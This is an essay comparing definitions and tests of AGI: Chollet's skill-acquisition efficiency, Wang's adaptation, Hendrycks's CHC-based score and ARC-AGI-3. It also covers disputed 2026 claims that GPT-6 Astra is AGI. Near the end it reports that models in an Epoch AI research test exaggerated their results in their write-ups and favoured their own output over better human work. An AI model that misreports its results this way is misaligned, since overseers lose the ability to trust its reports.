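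Within that range, Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His reason is that with enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, developers can make a system excellent at almost any task they know about in advance, yet it may be unable to do the next one. If two students start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard at chess after 100 games while the other needs 100,000, his definition counts the first as more intelligent. The definition takes account of a system's built-in knowledge, how much practice it gets, and how far the real task differs from the practice.

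Chollet measures that last quantity, the generalisation difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts from the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice. The question is how much information someone would have to add to turn that program into the shortest one that succeeds at the real task:

generalisation difficulty = bits still needed, given the practice program ÷ total bits in the successful program

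If the successful program is 1,000 bits long and someone who already has the practice program needs another 300 bits to produce it, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already works, the difficulty is 0, and success shows no ability to generalise. As Bennett notes, Chollet's mathematics derives from Legg and Hutter's and also relies on the length of the shortest program, so it has the same practical problem. Chollet got round this by designing a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. An AGI in his sense would learn new skills at least as efficiently as a human.

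*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has to act before it knows enough, and with less time and memory than it would need to find the best answer. A program that sorts a list doesn't qualify, however useful it is, because it has a reliable method for every input it will receive.

Wang includes scarcity because, as he argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties. He adds that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gains resources. This directly challenges Legg and Hutter, whose measure gives its highest score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, recommends giving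 success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or an expert intelligent. That seems right, since a system that kept adapting but never achieved anything would be a strange example of intelligence.

Wang's definition does not require a system to match humans either. Bennett also favours a definition based on adaptation, but would reserve "AGI" for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

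### One system, ten verdicts

Suppose researchers test a system on six skills. For each skill, they compare the system with adults who have that skill and with a broad sample of adults with a secondary education. For the last skill, everyone gets the same instructions and amount of practice.

| Skill | Percentile among skilled adults | Percentile among adults generally |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 99.9 |
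| Programming | 99 | 99.9 |
| Writing reports | 92 | 98 |
| Reading social situations | 60 | 60 |
| Planning a long project | 55 | 75 |
| Learning an unfamiliar task | 35 | 35 |

If these six skills stand for all cognitive work, the definitions give the following verdicts.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Pass | It can attempt all six |
| As good as most people at most things | Pass | It beats the median adult at five of six |
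| What people can typically do | Probably pass | A slow learner can still learn |
| Competent AGI | Pass, if five out of six is enough | It beats the median skilled adult at five |
| Most economically valuable work | Unclear | It does well at tasks but might fail at whole jobs |
| Expert AGI | Fail | It reaches the 90th percentile at only three of six |
| The full range of human cognition | Fail | It learns slowly and equals the best people at nothing |
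| Learning as efficiently as a human | Fail | Most people learn faster |
| Powerful AI | Fail | The top 1% is a long way below a Nobel laureate |
| Better than the smartest humans at everything | Fail | It is the best at none of the six |

It is unclear whether this system meets the economic definition, because jobs are bundles of tasks. An accountant spends most of the week on work that the system does well, but also has to learn a new client's odd bookkeeping. If an employer can give that part to a person, the system outperforms humans at most of the work. If not, it may be unable to do the job.

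Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass to count as "Competent AGI". A system that passes five out of six, failing only at learning new skills, scores 83%, so it would fail if the requirement were 90%. Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. If learning is compulsory, this system fails whatever percentage is required.

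Legg is linked to both sides of this dispute. The system probably qualifies as AGI under his podcast definition. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, would find "significant cognitive weaknesses" in any system below the median in even one faculty.

The tables contain too little information to apply Legg and Hutter's formula or Wang's definition. Wang's definition requires a system to keep adapting while it works. If its developers stop it from learning after training, it may have excellent scores but hardly adapt. Chollet would also want to know how the system got its 99 in mathematics, because a score that came from practising on millions of similar problems would count for much less than one that came from practising on a few hundred.

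### Would more evidence settle the argument?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts in politics, art and morality over which competent people never stop disagreeing. "Democracy" is a standard example. Calling a country democratic partly describes it and partly praises it, so further facts about its elections may not end an argument over whether the word applies.

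Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of the same features. Calling a machine intelligent is a kind of praise. Intelligence has many parts, which people weigh differently, and new cases lead them to revise what they mean by it. The rivals also know that they use the word differently, and take advantage of it. In 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. Aguilera Briones writes that three prominent approaches (Google DeepMind's levels, Chollet's efficiency, and a test based on the abilities of a well-educated adult) are "three quantities", not three estimates of one quantity.

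AGI may not fully fit Gallie's account. He also required the rivals to accept a common original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, although Chollet thinks even humans are general only in a limited sense, and Legg and Hutter designed their measure not to depend on humans at all.

Other researchers think the science is still young. Wang grants that many scientific concepts got good definitions only after research on them had matured, and that physics and chemistry acquired their boundaries gradually. MIRI similarly notes that engineers worked on self-driving cars without a precise definition of the term. Bennett cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that only long-term scientific investigation will settle the debate about AGI.

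The history of computer chess supports them, because evidence did change what people meant by general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they added that there might be some trick to it. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a grandmaster-strength program would bring people very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Then engineers built such programs, which could do nothing else, and chess stopped being a plausible sign of general intelligence.

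According to Wang, AI researchers disagree about which problems to study, whereas researchers in other sciences agree on the problems even when they have competing theories.

Each side is probably right about a different part of the dispute. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so for people the choice of test matters less. The definitions give such different verdicts on the invented system because it is excellent at mathematics and poor at learning. Whether real systems will stay this uneven is an empirical question. If skill and learning turn out to rise together, many of the definitions will agree in practice, and people could agree that a machine was AGI without agreeing on what the word means. For example, a machine that was better than the best human at all six skills, including learning, would satisfy every definition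 in the second table apart from the requirements about autonomy, speed and numbers.

Below that level, evidence can't settle whether the standard should be a typical adult or a Nobel laureate, so someone has to decide. People can make such decisions even without new facts. In 2006 astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though nobody disputed its size or orbit, and engineers agreed on levels for self-driving cars. "Essentially contested" therefore seems a little too pessimistic. But much more money depends on the definition of "AGI" than on that of "planet". Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce success, which can change the company's value and trigger or delay regulation. The people with the most influence over the choice therefore have strong reasons to prefer different definitions.

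## Can a definition of AGI be turned into a test?

Anyone who turns a definition of AGI into a test has to decide which tasks count and which humans set the standard, both of which a definition can leave vague, and how to combine the results. Some researchers have borrowed the tests that psychologists give to people, and others have invented puzzles that nobody can study for. A sceptic and an optimist have also bet money on how AI will perform on a list of ten tasks.

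### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of today's AI. Their test scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many mental tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, both tests probably draw on the same underlying ability. A century of such work has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. One standard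 version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed their ten from the rest.

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, which the test divides among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (working out a rule from examples), two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. One question about what other people know is whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, with half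 marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip when only some cities have direct flights | 0 | 7 |
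| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
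| Total | | 27% | 57% |

More than half of the 30-point rise came from reasoning, vision and hearing. GPT-4 had scored nothing in all three, in the case of vision and hearing because it couldn't process images or sound. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Both got zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, so all their points for retrieval came from producing ideas and words fluently.

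Hendrycks and colleagues think developers partly hide these weaknesses through "capability contortions", which use a model's strengths to compensate for them. For example, a model that can't remember last week's conversations can reread a transcript each time. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

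The test describes tasks instead of giving a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model on new examples. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

The human standard used in the test is also less clear than it looks. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. Burnell and colleagues cite the paper as one of several efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. If a typical graduate scored 85%, a machine could match well-educated adults and still be 15 points short of "AGI".

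### The trouble with averages

Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights also depend on how the abilities are divided. The standard list of 16 abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one, but the test counts them as two, so long-term memory gets a fifth of the points. Counting them as one of nine equally weighted abilities would have raised GPT-5's score to 61%.

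In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the test treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% for speed would earn nine points, even if it could not retain anything new from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticises the use of the arithmetic mean, which lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another.

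One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 0%. If its memory storage score then rose from 0% to 1%, its overall score would jump to 39%, while raising memory storage further to 10% would add only another ten points. That seems at least as misleading as the simple average.

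Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The weights and the type of average don't affect what counts as AGI, because a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks on everything. But they do affect any claim about how far away AGI is, and readers can easily take a score of 57% as such a claim.

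### Puzzles nobody can revise for

A model can earn many of Hendrycks and colleagues' points using knowledge from its training. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed ARC-AGI so that such knowledge would not help. In the 2019 version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might show blue squares scattered above a red line, and the second might show the same squares dropped onto the line. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle. The second version, from 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes each.

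Because every puzzle is different, memorising old ones doesn't help. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains how a developer can get round this. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised on something close to every puzzle in the hidden test.

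The foundation believes that this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model had therefore almost certainly seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice. Entrants in open competitions took longer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they first passed the second version's 85% prize threshold in December 2026.

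The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out by experimenting what the keys do and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected any level that a program pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers made the private ones different to reduce the advantage of practising on the public ones.

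A player's score depends on how few actions it needs:

level score = (actions by the human baseline ÷ actions by the AI)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five-fifteenths. If an AI matches the baseline on level one, takes twice as many actions on levels two and three, and then gets stuck, it scores 15% for finishing three of the five levels.

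The formula counts only actions, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's interest in how much experience a learner needs, but it makes the comparison with people less complete, because they had about 20 minutes per game.

### Which humans set the baseline?

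The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco, paid them for 90-minute sessions, and gave them an extra $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game went into the test only if at least two of them finished it. On this basis, the foundation says humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3.

That means at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across all the public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. On the second version of the test, the average person scored 60%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2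 benchmark*.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up or ran out of time don't count. On the hardest levels, that can leave only two people. The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but changed the rule because one lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone could not match. A machine that scores 100% is therefore about as efficient as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which few people, and perhaps none, could achieve.

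The foundation never presented a perfect score as proof of AGI. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that people could be "very confident" AGI had not arrived while the test remained unsolved, but that solving the test would not mean AGI had arrived. This is reasonable if learning unfamiliar games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. ARC Prize repeated the point in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published after a model had nearly solved the test. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and the foundation is already considering tests of open-ended innovation.

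The first half of Donkers's claim is weaker than it sounds, because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability to learn. The test harness, the software around a model, controls what the model can remember between moves. The same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with the standard harness. But people keep their train of thought between key presses, so the harness that preserves reasoning seems closer to the conditions for human players.

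Researchers also disagree about which ability the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception is the obstacle, because a model that had scored zero on one game reached 97% with a harness that outside researchers had built. The same harness did not help the model on another game, so the ability being measured may vary from game to game.

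### A profile and a list of feats

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues would score a system separately on each of ten faculties, with no overall score. Each score would be the percentage of adults in their sample whom the system beats. The tasks would be private, and outsiders would check both the tasks and the results.

Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties are quite different from the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, although both groups relied on research into human thinking. Only Burnell and colleagues list attention and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Mathematics and speed each earn a tenth of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but neither is a separate faculty in Burnell and colleagues' list. The choice of abilities for an AGI test evidently can't be settled by research into human thinking alone, so test designers still have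 to use their own judgment.

The framework is so far a plan for a test, and its sample profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say researchers lack good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social understanding, and Google DeepMind launched a public competition to create them.

Tools also make testing difficult. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its tools, and giving people the same tools. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

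In a footnote, they consider requiring a machine to match the best person in the sample at every faculty, which is close to Suleyman's 2023 definition. They point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The best score keeps rising as researchers test more people and find more talented ones, while the median changes little.

Marcus, the sceptic who also worked on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, took a less scientific approach in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

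| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

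To win, an AI must do at least eight of the ten tasks. Only six are below the top standard, so it must do at least two of the hardest four. It can't be ten unrelated systems, but developers may adapt it to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Both men agree that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

Training a model specifically for these tasks would be much harder than training one for grid puzzles, because there is no automatic check for a Pulitzer-quality novel. For the same reason, the result depends on a panel of judges with broad discretion. The list also sets a far higher standard than "general" implies. One reader commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries would require something close to superintelligence, and hardly any human could do eight of the ten.

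### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists often care less about a test's task than about what performance on it predicts. Few jobs involve repeating digits backwards, but people who do it well tend to be good at other things that require holding information in mind. A very simple program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities correlate in people, and they may not correlate the same way in machines.

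There is some evidence that machine abilities are related too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities of AI systems correlated strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. That might reflect something like general intelligence, or just that bigger models learn more of everything. In either case, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person.

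Burnell and colleagues accept that some features of human thinking may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities that people lack. For example, a language model takes in text directly instead of seeing it, so it doesn't have to recognise letters on a page, but this also causes odd weaknesses in spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Both groups start from human psychology because people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to begin there, but it doesn't make the tests valid for machines.

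A test can also miss what a system does without being prompted. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough for AGI. A system might answer every question correctly but never start useful work on its own.

### Is there a "human level" to match?

All these tests depend on there being a human level for a machine to reach, but people vary a great deal across many abilities. Suppose "human level" meant being above the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of faculties is plausible. In that case, if scores followed bell curves, one person in 11 would pass.

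People can also lack an ability entirely. A blind person would lose most of the ten points for visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Defenders of the test could fairly reply that it is meant for machines, and that a machine unable to see could not do everything that well-educated adults can. But that makes the test a measure of how completely a machine could replace people rather than of whether it is intelligent.

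Some researchers doubt that a single scale makes sense. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, so a system can be far ahead of people in one and behind in another. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, Melanie Mitchell pointed out that many researchers who study biological intelligence doubt that its "cognitive" part can exist apart from the body, emotions and social life. If they are right, a test that leaves out the body measures only part of human ability.

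Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, said in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at moving around the physical world and dealing with each other, but computers easily beat them at chess. In his view, people think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve.

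That month, Demis Hassabis publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess in the first place, as well as science and airliners.

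LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. He treated the optic nerve as a million signals, each on or off, and a visual task as a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible pattern of signals. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can have at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different arrangements, so it could perform only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks.

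The calculation shows that people are not universal learners, but Hassabis had already accepted that. Almost all of those tasks are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want done and no finite machine could learn either. Humans can learn a very wide range of the tasks that people care about, and it seems reasonable to call that "general". LeCun's argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "human level", because it suggests that people have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine to share it.

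## Has AGI already been reached?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

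### Who claimed what

Brockman's comments were more tentative than his slogan. He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), but left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

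He was also unsure which model would count as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch, he thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

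His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that a week earlier Altman had told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, though he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The three men may have been using different definitions, but in that case OpenAI had no single position for outsiders to check.

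In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, Huang described the progress "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years". He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). If he was right then, Astra can't have been the model that brought AGI about.

Huang also had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), his post promised 400,000 more. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Investors seem to have been indifferent, and Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

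Musser recounts that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The essay appeared about three years before OpenAI released Astra.

### The objections

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that Huang's post was false. Forrester in turn criticises Marcus for judging Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, although Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI with a lower bar.

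Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Such failures probably exist, given how uneven these models are. But his argument only works against definitions that require every human ability, because a system could fail at some things a child can do and still be as good as most people at most things.

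Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He still finds that it lacks a creative spark. Presumably his first remark covers only the work he has given it. If Astra could do everything that Goertzel, who has spent decades in AI research, can do at a desk, it would satisfy several definitions of AGI.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data and computing power the models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better. His complaint about wasteful learning is serious for anyone who shares Chollet's definition. But the system he describes would surpass people, so Astra could fall short of it without being below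 human level.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim for a different reason. She told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against, and that a high score on a benchmark shows only strong performance on that benchmark. Her argument applies equally to confident claims that AGI has not arrived.

### What the tests found

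The most impressive evidence for Astra is its performance on the unfamiliar video games of ARC-AGI-3. With the harness that preserved its private reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize.

Once a leading model worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need much more trial and error than people. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" recorded one step of a plan.

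Other companies soon caught up. The table compares scores from the standard harness to the best scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard-harness score for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's main public model, comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The standard-harness score for GPT-6.2 Astra is an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes in another post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

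| Model | Release | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and behind it in the other, so even their ranking depends on the software used with them. Progress was very fast on both measures. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, has a best score of 7.8% on the same page. The third version of the test also seems to measure a skill quite separate from the one earlier versions measured. In October, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78% on the second version and only 6% on the third.

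ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover only a small part of that.

Astra's results on other benchmarks, which OpenAI published in *GPT-6 Astra*, are much less even.

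| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

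The comparisons with Claude are slightly unreliable. The Next Web reports that five figures in OpenAI's post changed after publication, and that one Claude model's FrontierMath score dropped from 87.8% to 78%.

A more basic problem is that these percentages come without a human baseline. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be above a typical office worker's score if the worker got 30%, but far below it if the worker got 95%. Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so these scores alone can't establish whether a machine meets them.

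Astra isn't the best model at everything either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra the highest overall score at its release, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

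Five days after the launch, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

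An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, as the AGI Society explains, although many people took it as support for the claims about Astra. Astra helped put the argument into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's internal models than about Astra, the product Brockman and Huang were praising. It also shows extraordinary ability in one field, which is not the same as generality.

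The AGI Society also compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. Researchers have not directly tested Astra on several of the abilities involved. Some tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, require a body, which Astra doesn't have.

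### How the models did at real work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap is good evidence that benchmarks miss something employers care about.

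The models were mostly weak in judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to notice their mistakes. Still, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff are presumably well above average at this kind of analysis, so a model that does worse than them might still beat most people who do similar work.

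In October Epoch tested whether AI could do original AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the human researchers' paper. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human technique, did better but did not fully succeed.

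That was a demanding comparison. The human paper was a success, and nobody knows how many projects other researchers tried and abandoned at the same time. If Epoch had given the same budget to a hundred qualified people, many of them would probably have failed too. The models couldn't match good published research in this case, but most definitions of AGI require much less than that.

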